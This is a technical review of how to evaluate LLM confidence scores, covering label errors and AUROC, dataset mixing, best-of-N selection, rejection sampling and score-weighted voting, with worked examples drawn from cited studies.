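### Random errors and shared bias

Santilli and colleagues work out what label errors do to the AUROC. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the score, once the true correctness is fixed, their formula simplifies to

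measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5).

When a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.8 is measured as 0.74 and one of 0.7 as 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but the better score still has the higher measured AUROC, unless chance variation in a small sample reverses the order.

Even random labelling errors can make the same score look much worse on a more accurate model. Suppose a grader flips 5% of labels at random and a score has a true AUROC of 0.9 on each of two models. If a model is right half the time, the measured AUROC is 0.86. If it is right 95% of the time, the measured AUROC drops to 0.70, because half of the answers labelled incorrect are really correct.

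Labeling errors do more damage when they depend on something the score also uses, because they can change which score has the highest AUC. Suppose a model gives one answer to each of eight questions, and each question has a two-word reference answer. Every correct answer contains the reference, and no incorrect answer shares a word with it. One score is based only on length and ranks shorter answers higher. Another ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

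| Words in the answer | Truth | ROUGE-L F1 | Label at 0.3 | Confidence from the perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct | 1.00 | correct | 0.80 |
| 3 | incorrect | 0 | incorrect | 0.40 |
| 4 | incorrect | 0 | incorrect | 0.30 |
| 5 | correct | 0.57 | correct | 0.75 |
| 14 | correct | 0.25 | incorrect | 0.90 |
| 15 | incorrect | 0 | incorrect | 0.20 |
| 16 | incorrect | 0 | incorrect | 0.10 |
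| 18 | correct | 0.20 | incorrect | 0.85 |

The length-only score orders 8 of 16 pairs correctly under the true labels, for an AUROC of 0.5, and the perfect score has an AUROC of 1. ROUGE-L mislabels the two long correct answers as incorrect, leaving 2 answers labelled correct and 6 labelled incorrect. Under these labels, the length-only score orders 10 of 12 pairs correctly, and its AUROC rises to 0.83. The perfect score's AUROC falls to 0.67, with only 8 of 12 pairs ordered correctly, because it assigns high confidence to the two mislabelled answers. More data would not help, since ROUGE-L would keep mislabelling long correct answers.

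Length is the easiest to spot of the factors that can affect both the uncertainty score and the correctness label. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. A similar problem could arise if the same language model judges the answers and supplies the confidence scores.

### How far the results move

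Santilli and colleagues kept the answers and scores fixed and changed only the correctness labels. They used seven labelling functions to test eight scores, including perplexity, semantic entropy and trained probes, on four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters each. The ranking of the scores changed with the labels. Answer length alone did about as well as real uncertainty scores under most labels based on overlap or embeddings, but came last under both kinds of language-model judge. The rankings were more stable among the labelling functions that agreed best with people.

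*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives a striking case. These are AUROCs for the answers of Mistral-7B to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, with labels from ROUGE-L and from GPT-4o mini as judge:

| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (from hidden states) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (from hidden states of several samples) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
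| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first. The paper says perplexity falls by 45.9%, but that figure divides the drop by the lower score. As a share of the starting score, the drop is 31%. The effect also depends on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, perplexity scored 0.709 and 0.700, and on TriviaQA it scored higher under the judge than under ROUGE-L.

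For Mistral, eRank and Eigenscore had correlations of 0.80 and 0.89 with answer length, which is consistent with their having benefited from ROUGE-L's bias against long answers. In another experiment, repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, raised the measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.935 with one repetition and to 0.964 with four.

Length can also be a real sign of error. In the same paper, with five worked examples in the prompt and labels from the judge, the average length of Mistral's samples had a mean AUROC of 0.713 over three question sets, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. Length came last in Santilli and colleagues' test, but they had asked for a single brief sentence, which probably left less variation in length for a score to use.

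### Picking the labels that suit a method

When the choice of labels changes how methods rank, a researcher can choose labels that make a particular method win. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 methods finished in the top three on question-answering tests, first using an average over several judges as the reference, then using the labelling function that suited each method best. The share of top-three finishes rose from 12.5% to 44.4% for perplexity, from 12.5% to 50% for the lowest token log-probability, and from 31% to 56% for answer length. Researchers who copy a threshold from earlier work could give a method a similar boost by accident.

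One remedy they propose, when only approximate labels exist, is to compute the AUROC separately with each of several judges, varying the model and the prompt, and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. The judging for all their experiments cost around $40, so expense is not a good reason to use only one judge. However, averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

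They also recommend tasks whose answers can be checked exactly, and they used one, COLLIE, to test the judges. COLLIE is a set of writing tasks with formal constraints, so a valid answer can look nothing like the reference. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced a ranking of the uncertainty methods that correlated with the ranking from exact checking.

Other tests avoid correctness labels by checking whether uncertainty is higher for unanswerable questions, or whether it rises as a program shuffles more of the words in a passage. The labels for these tests are reliable, but detecting such inputs is a different task from detecting wrong answers. A score could be high for shuffled text and still be low for a confident factual error.

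Ielanskyi and colleagues combine results using Elo ratings, as in chess. Each pairing of a model with a dataset is a game, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. This allows comparisons between methods tested on partly different tasks, but a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.2, so the ratings can't replace the AUROCs.

### Checking a judge against people

Ilia and Aziz tested whether a judge that agrees well with people also gives reliable AUROCs. They collected human labels for four models' answers to 300 questions, in three groups of 100, and calculated the AUROC of seven uncertainty scores with human and automatic labels. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence had the highest AUROC under human labels, 0.92. Its AUROC fell by 0.11 on average when the labels came from judges with an F1 above 0.7 against the human labels. With labels from middling judges, it fell by 0.22,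 and stated confidence typically ranked fourth.

The AUROC of the best scores generally fell most. On average over the 12 combinations of model and question group, the good judges lowered the AUROC of the best score by about 0.04 and left that of the worst almost unchanged. Purely random label errors would cause some of this, because they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 and the best score is furthest above it. Random errors would not normally change the order of the scores, though with 100 answers per combination, some scores are likely to change places by chance.

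Ilia and Aziz's finding that judges with nearly the same F1 could produce quite different rankings is more useful in practice. F1 summarises how many mistakes a judge makes, but the effect on the AUROC depends on whether those mistakes fall on high-confidence or low-confidence answers. They therefore recommend labelling a sample by hand, computing the AUROC of every score with both the hand labels and the judge's labels, and comparing the results. In their experiments, a fairly small sample was enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

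### Few errors or none

The AUROC can be computed only if the model gets at least one answer right and at least one wrong. Otherwise, its formula divides by zero, even if the correctness labels are perfect.

Nazzal (2026) encountered this problem in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*. Five OpenAI models read invented patient descriptions, judged whether each patient more likely had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model saw 36 cases with a right answer, each in three differently worded prompts, for a total of 108 trials. The error counts below are calculated from the accuracies.

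| Model | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |

The confidence of gpt-5.5 still varied with the strength and completeness of the evidence, so it may contain useful information, but the test can't show whether it would be lower on a mistake. The AUROC is therefore undefined, and setting it to 1 or 0.5 would be wrong. If a faulty grader had rejected a few of the model's 108 correct answers, the AUROC would have been defined, but it would have reflected only the grader's mistakes.

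The other figures are less reliable than their three decimal places suggest. The AUROC for gpt-4.1-mini averages only four numbers, one for each error, so moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower it by 0.25. The errors aren't independent either. A detailed breakdown for gpt-4.1-nano lists seven errors instead of six, and five of them fell on the same three cases. Differences based on four and six errors are very weak evidence for Nazzal's cautious suggestion that stronger models don't necessarily have more informative confidence, though it may be true.

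More trials on the same easy cases would add few errors. Nazzal proposes adding cases near the boundary between the two diagnoses, where the models are more likely to fail. This would make the AUROC measurable, but it would then reflect performance on hard cases rather than on an ordinary mix of patients.

### Mixing easy and hard test sets

Combining datasets supplies more errors, but a score's AUROC can then rise because the score separates the easier dataset from the harder one, just as it can rise from separating easier questions from harder ones. Mixing can also lower the AUROC of a good score. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right on an easy set and 10 of 100 on a hard one. Within each set, a score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it gives every hard-set answer more confidence than any easy-set answer, perhaps because the hard set is arithmetic and digits have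 high token probabilities. Its AUROC is 1 on each set and 0.19 on the mixture.

Recognising easy tasks can raise the AUC substantially. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) predicted whether AI agents would fail at their tasks. It reached a pooled AUROC of 0.826 using descriptive data about the task and none about the agent's attempt.

In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) tested whether mixing question sets can reverse which of two uncertainty scores has the higher AUC. They compared 35 scores on 11,019 answers from one model to four question sets. In the half of the data held out for confirmation, they found 239 pairs in which one score beat the other on all four sets. For 66 of those pairs, some mixture of the sets put the loser ahead. Converting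 each score's values to ranks within each question set removed all 66 reversals. But the conversion also discards any real information about which set is harder, and a deployed system could use it only if the kind of question could be identified.

The effect of mixing test sets also depends on how the answers are labelled. On one mixture, average token entropy had an AUC 0.123 lower than a score based on distances between hidden states, although its AUC was higher on every set separately. With two other ways of labelling the same answers, its AUC on the mixture was higher by 0.216 and 0.307. Movahhedrad and colleagues found 62 such reversals between separate and mixed sets in the first half of the data, but only 13 recurred in the second half under all three kinds of label.

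### Comparing different models

Two models make different errors even on identical questions with perfect labels. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that AUROCs for detecting errors cannot be compared directly between models, because each model's answers define a separate classification problem.

A better model can have a lower AUROC. Suppose model A gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. Ten of its errors have the lowest confidence, and the other ten are scattered at random among the correct answers, so its AUROC is about 0.75. Model B fixes the ten low-confidence errors but keeps the scattered ones, so its AUROC is about 0.5. A user is still better off with B, because withholding A's ten least confident answers leaves an error rate of 11%, while B has an error rate of 10% while answering all 100 questions.

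This affects comparisons between models in most of the literature. Zhou and colleagues found that the logit gap ranked answers to the same question much better for Qwen3-8B than for GPT-OSS-20B, but they evaluated the gap on each model's own answers. The result doesn't show that Qwen's confidence would have been more informative on the errors GPT-OSS made. Comparing several scores on one model's answers avoids the problem, because every score is tested on the same correct and incorrect answers.

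### What to report with an AUROC

A reader needs the following to interpret the number:

- The labelling method, with its threshold, or the judge model and its prompt. A hand-labelled sample should accompany it, with the AUROC of each score under both sets of labels.
- The number of correct and incorrect answers and the number of distinct questions. For gpt-4.1-mini, "0.786, from 104 correct and 4 incorrect answers to 36 cases" is a far more honest result than "0.786".
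- A confidence interval from resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together.
- The AUROC for each dataset separately, and the proportions of the mixture behind any pooled figure.
- Whether the pairs come from the same question, from different questions or from both.
- The AUROC of answer length alone and, for pooled results, of a predictor that knows only the dataset or task.
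- The model and sampling settings that produced the answers, and whether every score rated the same ones. If a method failed on some answers and the authors dropped them, the comparison should use only the answers that all the methods could score.

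## Choosing the best of N answers by score

AUROC measures best-of-N selection only indirectly, because it compares pairs of answers, while a user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Selection accuracy, the share of questions on which that answer is correct, measures the result directly. To interpret it, a reader also needs the accuracy of a random sample, the accuracy of majority voting, and coverage@N on the same questions.

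These reference points can be far apart. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed published answers to 128 problems from MATH. A random answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 27% of the time. Majority voting levelled off near 43%, while coverage@N reached 98%. On more than half of the problems, then, at least one answer was correct but voting chose a wrong one. Drawing more samples doesn't help voting when the model's most common answer is wrong.

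The average solve rate is a poor predictor of how fast coverage grows. If the model had a 27% chance of solving each problem, ten samples would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The formulas below therefore apply to one question at a time, and accuracy on a set of questions is the average of the results.

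### Two samples

Let p be the solve rate, the chance that a random answer to the question is correct. With two samples, both are correct with probability p², and then the choice doesn't matter. Exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). The correct one then has the higher confidence with a probability equal to the question's AUROC, by definition. Therefore

accuracy of best-of-2 = p² + 2p(1 − p) · AUROC.

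A random sample has accuracy p. Subtracting it leaves a gain of p(1 − p)(2 · AUROC − 1), as Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) also derive in *ROC-n-reroll*. In percentage points, the gain is:

| Solve rate | AUROC 0.6 | AUROC 0.8 | AUROC 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 1.8 | 5.4 | 9 |
| 30% or 70% | 4.2 | 12.6 | 21 |
| 50% | 5 | 15 | 25 |

Over a set of questions, the factor p(1 − p) gives the most weight to those the model gets right about half the time. The share of same-question pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one weights questions the same way, so it determines the gain from a second sample exactly, while the plain average of the questions' AUROCs does not. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the share of correctly ordered pairs was no better than chance for the larger Gemma model, so best-of-2 selection by the logit gap would not have improved accuracy.

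### More than two samples

With three or more samples, the AUROC no longer determines the accuracy. Let Y be the confidence of a random correct answer, and let H(y) be the share of all answers, correct and incorrect, that score below y. Take any one of the N samples. It is correct with probability p, and it then wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability H(Y)^(N − 1). Any of the N samples could be the winner, so

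selection accuracy = N · p · E[H(Y)^(N − 1)],

where E is the average over the scores of correct answers. Iyengar proves this for independent samples whose scores never tie. For N = 2 it reduces to the earlier formula. A correct answer outscores another correct answer half the time and outscores an incorrect one with a probability equal to the AUROC, so E[H(Y)] is p/2 + (1 − p) · AUROC.

The top of the score range matters so much because of the exponent. When N is 64, an answer that scores above half of all answers has essentially no chance of beating the other 63. One that scores above 95% of them wins 4% of the time, and one that scores above 99% wins 53% of the time. The AUROC gives no special weight to the top scores, but as N grows, the winner comes from an ever smaller fraction of answers at the top, and selection accuracy approaches the share of those answers that are correct.

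Scores with few possible values, such as confidence stated in whole percentages, behave slightly differently because many answers tie. With enough samples, some answers will have the highest confidence the model ever states for that question, and the system picks one of them at random. If that highest value is 100% and only 70% of the answers with it are correct, selection accuracy levels off at 70%.

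A similar argument gives a way to measure selection accuracy with little computation. Suppose a tester has M graded answers to a question, ranked from most to least confident. The answer in position k is selected in C(M − k, N − 1) of the C(M, N) possible sets of N, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these fractions for the correct answers gives the average accuracy over every possible set, without sampling. In the World Cup example, the correct answer ranks first of four, so with N = 2 it is selected in 3 of the 6 sets.

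### A score with an AUROC of 0.9 that fails

Suppose the model answers some question correctly half the time. One tenth of its incorrect answers score higher than every correct answer, and the rest score lower than every correct answer. The AUROC is then 0.9.

Best-of-N selection succeeds if the samples include a correct answer and none of the high-scoring incorrect ones, which are 5% of all answers. The chance of drawing none of these is 0.95^N. Subtracting the chance that every sample is a low-scoring incorrect answer gives

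selection accuracy = 0.95^N − 0.45^N.

| Samples | Best-of-N | Random choice above a threshold | Coverage@N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 77% | 87% | 94% |
| 8 | 66% | 91% | 99.6% |
| 64 | 4% | 91% | 100% |

Accuracy peaks at four samples. By 64, the samples nearly always include one of the high-scoring wrong answers, which is then chosen. Someone who tested only two and four samples would see accuracy rising and might well decide to generate more.

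The third column uses a different rule, which Iyengar also analyses. The system picks at random among the answers whose confidence passes a threshold, and counts as wrong if none does. If a share s of all answers passes and a share c of those is correct, the rule's accuracy is c · (1 − (1 − s)^N), which can't fall as N grows. Here the threshold lies just below the confidence of the correct answers, so s is 0.55 and c is 10/11. The rule works much better than taking the top answer, but it requires finding a threshold, which best-of-N selection doesn't need.

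Swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the example gives a score with an AUROC of 0.1, which is worse than chance. Choosing the higher-scoring of two samples lowers accuracy to 30%, but choosing the highest-scoring of 64 gives a correct answer 96% of the time, because a tenth of the correct answers now outscore everything else.

Real scores are unlikely to be this extreme, but the same thing can happen with less extreme ones. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers each follow a bell curve, with a higher mean for correct answers. If the two curves are equally wide, selection accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. If the curve for incorrect answers is even slightly wider, accuracy eventually approaches zero, however high the AUROC, though this may take more samples than anyone would draw.

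Accuracy at large N is hard to forecast. Iyengar tried to predict the accuracy of choosing among up to 16 attempts by a coding agent from a handful of attempts at each task. The prediction was about 5 points too high using the observed scores at the top of the range, and 7 points too low with a bell curve in their place. Even an improved version of the method had a larger average error (3.3 points) than a simple curve fitted to the first few results (1.6 points).

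### What the shape of the ROC curve determines

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for one question, selection accuracy depends only on the solve rate and the score's ROC curve. Let F be the false positive rate at some threshold, and T(F) the true positive rate at the same threshold. Then

selection accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) · N · ∫ ψ(F)^(N − 1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1,

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

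This is the earlier formula written in terms of the incorrect answers. ψ(F) is the share of all answers that fall below the threshold, so it corresponds to H. The term after the minus sign is the probability that an incorrect answer is chosen. For a perfect score, T(F) is always 1 and the expression becomes 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is coverage@N.

The slope of the ROC curve at a given threshold compares how often correct and incorrect answers get that score. A slope of 4 means that a correct answer is four times as likely as an incorrect one to land there. The curve starts at the bottom left with the highest scores, so its slope L at the origin describes the answers that win when N is large. As N grows, selection accuracy approaches

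L · p / (L · p + 1 − p).

With L = 4, the limit is 80% for a question the model solves half the time and 31% for one it solves a tenth of the time. If some correct answers outscore every incorrect one, the limit is 100%. In the failing example, the curve stays at zero until F reaches 0.1, so L and the limit are both zero.

Dorner and colleagues also show that selection accuracy never falls as N grows if the ROC curve is concave (its slope never increases from left to right). Concavity means that a higher score never indicates worse odds of being correct. So if more samples lower selection accuracy on some question, and the drop is not due to chance, then within some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are more likely to be wrong.

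### Sampling until an answer passes

Best-of-N selection always draws N answers, whereas rejection sampling draws them one at a time and returns the first whose confidence reaches a threshold. If a share s of all answers passes, rejection sampling needs 1/s samples on average. Its accuracy is the share of passing answers that are correct, p · T / s, where p is the share of all answers that are correct and T is the share of correct answers that pass.

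Dorner and colleagues prove that, when the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N selection if both use the same number of samples on average. For example, if the score perfectly separates correct answers from wrong ones and the model is right half the time, rejection sampling needs two samples on average and is always right, while best-of-2 is right 75% of the time. Best-of-2 draws a second sample even when the first is correct, and stops after two even when both are wrong. The advantage of rejection sampling shrinks as the number of samples grows, and both methods approach the same limit in accuracy.

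The paper names two practical drawbacks of rejection sampling. The user controls how much computation it uses only indirectly, through the threshold, and the samples are hard to generate in parallel. The theorem also allows a different threshold for every question, whereas a system with a single threshold needs confidence scores that are comparable across questions. If every answer to a hard question scores below that threshold, the system will keep sampling and return nothing. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it only compares scores for answers to the same question.

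*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, by Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), expresses the error rate of rejection sampling through Youden's index J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate at the chosen threshold. The error rate is (1 − p)(1 − p · J / s), where p is the share of generated answers that are correct and s is the share that pass. If p is 0.5, and 80% of correct and 20% of incorrect answers pass, then J is 0.6, s is 0.5 and the error rate is 20%. The paper also considers limits on how far the returned answers may stray from what the model would normally generate. Ordinary rejection sampling can break such a limit, so Mukherjee and colleagues propose versions that sometimes accept an answer that failed. They conclude that these versions are better when the limit is tight, and that best-of-N methods are better when it is loose.

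The limit on selection may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues consider a model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every answer that passes the threshold and a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible model gives the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling, including the mistakes.

### Why small tests don't predict large N

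With few samples, the low end of the score range matters most. Rejection sampling with a lenient threshold draws few samples because it discards only the least confident answers. If all the discarded answers are incorrect, accuracy at first rises by p, the accuracy of a single sample, for each unit increase in the average number of samples drawn. This is the fastest possible rate. If a fraction p of the discarded answers are correct, accuracy doesn't rise at all. With many samples, the top of the range matters instead, and a score that separates correct from incorrect answers well at one end may not do so at the other.

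Dorner and colleagues prove this formally. For any score whose selection accuracy has a limit below 100% as N grows, and any number n, there is another score with nearly the same selection accuracy for every N up to n but a limit of 100%, and a third with a limit of zero. For example, suppose one answer in 10,000 is incorrect but scores above all the others. With 64 samples, this can change the accuracy by at most 0.6 points, but with 100,000 samples, such an answer is almost always selected. If the ROC curve is assumed to be concave, the limit cannot be zero, but it can still be 100%.

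The theory was tested on 1,000 sampled answers to each of a few questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Other language models rated each answer from 0 to 10. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical across raters up to three samples and then diverged. The accuracies predicted by the formulas closely matched the measured ones. On a question where one rater's ROC curve was not fully concave, the errors stayed below one percentage point. But the same 1,000 answers supplied both the ROC curves and the measured accuracies, so the match confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how well a curve estimated from one batch of answers predicts accuracy on the next.

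They then ran both methods on all of GSM8K and MATH-500, using answers from Qwen3-1.7B and ratings from two larger Qwen3 models. Rejection sampling stopped after 25 failures on a question, which was then counted as wrong. It was still more accurate than best-of-N selection at the same average number of samples, though the gap closed as that number grew. On GSM8K, ratings from the 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models selected answers equally well when there were few samples, and the larger model's ratings did better only with more samples.

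### Self-certainty against majority voting

These experiments used a second model as the rater. Kang and colleagues instead tested best-of-N selection with scores computed from the generating model's own probabilities. They drew 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.6, selected one from the first N, and averaged the results over five repetitions. The baseline was the first answer from which a program could extract a final result. In the CRUXEval-O benchmark, a model must predict the output of short Python programs.

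| Questions | N | First answer | Perplexity | Self-certainty | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 8 | 17.7% | 20.4% | 20.9% | 22.5% |
| | 32 | 17.7% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 26.3% |
| GSM8K | 8 | 82.1% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| | 64 | 82.1% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 91.0% |
| MATH | 8 | 49.1% | 53.3% | 54.6% | 58.6% |
| | 64 | 49.1% | 52.0% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| CRUXEval-O | 8 | 42.9% | 44.7% | 45.4% | 47.6% |
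| | 64 | 42.9% | 45.1% | 45.8% | 50.4% |

In every row, majority voting did better than self-certainty, which did better than both perplexity and the first answer. On MATH with 64 samples, self-certainty gained 7.6 points over the first answer and voting gained 14.3. The gap between self-certainty and voting widened as N grew on every dataset except GSM8K.

Perplexity shows a mild form of the failure in the example above. On LiveBench-Math and MATH, choosing by perplexity was less accurate with the larger N. Kang and colleagues had removed answers without a final result, so some of the remaining answers with very low perplexity must have been wrong, and a larger set of samples is more likely to contain one. Of the scores they compared on LiveBench-Math, only self-certainty kept improving beyond 16 samples, while the others levelled off or declined.

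Choosing the answer with the highest self-certainty does worse than majority voting, which Kang and colleagues attribute to samples with spuriously high confidence. One such sample can decide a best-of-N selection, but it counts no more than any other in a majority vote. Their Borda voting therefore combines the two methods by giving more votes to answers that self-certainty ranks higher.

The pattern was the same with a reasoning model, although in a single trial. On moderately hard MATH problems, the first answer from a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters was right about 81% of the time. Choosing answers by self-certainty raised accuracy to 83.3% with 4 samples and 84.1% with 64. Voting raised it to 83.6% with 4 samples and 87.6% with 64.

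Voting is not an option for code, because two programs that do the same thing rarely have the same text. One substitute is universal self-consistency, in which the model reads all the samples and picks the one most consistent with the rest. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Kang and colleagues compared both methods with a single answer at temperature zero:

| Model | Single answer | Universal self-consistency, N = 8 | Self-certainty, N = 8 | Self-certainty, N = 64 |
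|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.1% | 19.0% | 21.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 52.1% | 54.5% | 54.7% | 55.4% |

Self-certainty gained about three points on both models, a modest improvement for 64 samples, and most of it came with the first eight. If people can write tests for the programs, running those tests will usually be a better way to choose. Otherwise, self-certainty is an option that needs almost no extra computation once the samples exist.

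A score that beats simpler methods on one kind of question may do worse than them on another. Iyengar used published answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with ratings by Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86–93% of the time with 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% for picking among the answers that a language-model judge had accepted. On GPQA, the Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, while the judge method was right 46–49% of the time. Nobody could have predicted this reversal from the score's properties on MATH-500, but grading a small sample of answers to the GPQA questions would have revealed it.

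### Reasoning or fluency

Confidence in a trace could be high because each step follows from the ones before, or merely because each sentence is the kind that the model often writes. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) tried to tell these apart. They drew ten answers to each question from three models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the small Phi-3.5-mini. They then kept the answers fixed and recomputed the scores in ways that should destroy any information about the logic connecting the steps:

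- Masking scores each step without the steps before it. A harsher version hides the question as well.
- Shuffling puts the steps in random order before scoring.
- A small evaluator, Qwen2.5-0.5B, supplies the probabilities instead of the much larger model that wrote the answer.

If selection accuracy barely changes, the score can't have depended much on the logic. Kim and Kim describe an average loss of less than one percentage point and conclude that the scores mainly reflect fluency. The tables in the latest version of the paper, from June 2026, don't support a figure that small. These are the accuracies of selection by self-certainty:

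| Model and questions | Unaltered | Steps masked | Question masked too | Shuffled | Small evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 95.6% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 52.0% | 45.5% | 42.9% | 44.4% | 32.8% or 45.0% |
| Qwen, LogiQA | 52.2% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 53.0% | 45.2% or 49.2% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 46.2% | 39.4% | 36.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% or 38.0% |
| Llama, LogiQA | 38.9% | 36.1% | 35.8% | 36.9% | 36.1% |
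| Phi, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 46.2% | 43.8% | 48.8% | 44.0% |
| Phi, LogiQA | 36.9% | 35.8% | 36.6% | 36.7% | 33.8% |

Three cells have two values because the paper's main table and its appendix disagree. For Qwen on GPQA-Diamond, the main table gives 32.8% with the small evaluator and the appendix gives 45.0%. A third table, which averages over the three models, matches the appendix, so the appendix's smaller drop of seven points is more likely to be right.

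The first row is uninformative because nearly all of Qwen's answers to MATH-500 are correct, so almost any choice will be right. In the other six rows, accuracy fell in 23 of 24 cells. Some of these losses could be due to chance, such as Qwen's loss of 13 out of 198 questions on GPQA-Diamond with masking. The consistent direction is harder to attribute to chance, and masking reduced Llama's correct answers on MATH-500 by 34 out of 500.

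The table above leaves out uninformative results. On AR-LSAT, a set of law-school admission questions with five options each, all three models scored between 16% and 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Llama and Phi were also near the guessing rate on GPQA-Diamond. The GSM8K results look faulty because Qwen scores 36% on these school math problems but 96% on much harder ones. Another table in the paper also puts Phi above 80% on GSM8K, while the main tables put it at 33%. Kim and Kim average over all five sets, including these results, which makes the losses look smaller.

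A more basic problem is that the tables don't give the accuracy of a randomly chosen answer. After masking, selection by self-certainty picked a correct Qwen answer on 45.5% of GPQA-Diamond questions. Most of the benefit of selection survived masking if a random answer is right 35% of the time, but almost none did if it is right 45% of the time. The experiment shows that self-certainty uses some information from earlier steps, but it can't show how much of the score's usefulness comes from fluency alone.

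Kim and Kim also paraphrased each step with GPT-4o mini, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. In a second test, they found that the beginning of a trace was enough to select answers well. They ran both tests only on Qwen's answers to MATH-500, where a worse selection could hardly lower accuracy. Otherwise, the second result would be surprising, because Zhou and colleagues found that the first 1,000 tokens of a trace contained no information about which answer to a question was correct.

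The choice of score mattered more than any of the alterations. On Llama's MATH-500 answers, self-certainty selected a correct answer 46.2% of the time, negative entropy 40.8%, and mean log-probability only 21.0%. Recomputing the log-probabilities with the small evaluator raised that last figure to 33.6%, and shuffling the steps raised it to 29.2%. These improvements suggest that selection by the original score was worse than chance, so adding noise helped. This may be because mean log-probability favors repetitive or unfinished texts, as Kang and colleagues found for perplexity, which ranks answers in the same way.

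The result doesn't rule out every use of log-probabilities. *PiCSAR* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers by the joint log-likelihood of the reasoning and the final answer, rather than by the mean log-probability over all tokens.

Kim and Kim propose subtracting half of the masked score from the ordinary one, so that the result depends more on the connections between steps. Averaged over the three models and five sets, this raised the accuracy of answers chosen by self-certainty from 38.7% to 39.1%. Most of the increase came from GPQA-Diamond, mainly from Phi, whose accuracy on that set's four-option questions rose from 21.7% to 25.8%.

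## Using scores to weight or discard votes

Best-of-N selection lets one sample with a spuriously high score decide the result, while majority voting ignores the scores altogether. When a program can tell which final answers match, a system can use both. In score-weighted voting, each sample votes for its own final answer with a weight wᵢ based on its confidence, so the total for an answer a is

V(a) = Σ wᵢ, summed over the samples i whose final answer is a.

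The system returns the answer with the largest total. If every weight is 1, this is majority voting.

Weighting votes helps only when it overturns a wrong majority, and wrong majorities are common on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found that voting was less likely than a single sample to give the right answer on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

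### A perfect ranking can lose the vote

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five samples. Four have the same wrong answer and a score of 1, and the fifth has the right answer and a score of 2. The ranking is perfect (AUROC 1), so best-of-5 selection returns the right answer, but the wrong answer wins a weighted vote 4 to 2. If the right answer swaps scores with one of the wrong ones, the AUROC drops to 0.375, and the wrong answer still wins the vote, now 5 to 1. Voting accuracy therefore can't show how well a score ranks answers.

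The vote also depends on the scale of the scores, while the AUROC depends only on their ranking. In the example, squaring the scores produces a tie at 4 to 4, cubing them makes the right answer win 8 to 4, and adding 10 to every original score makes it lose 44 to 12, all without changing the ranking.

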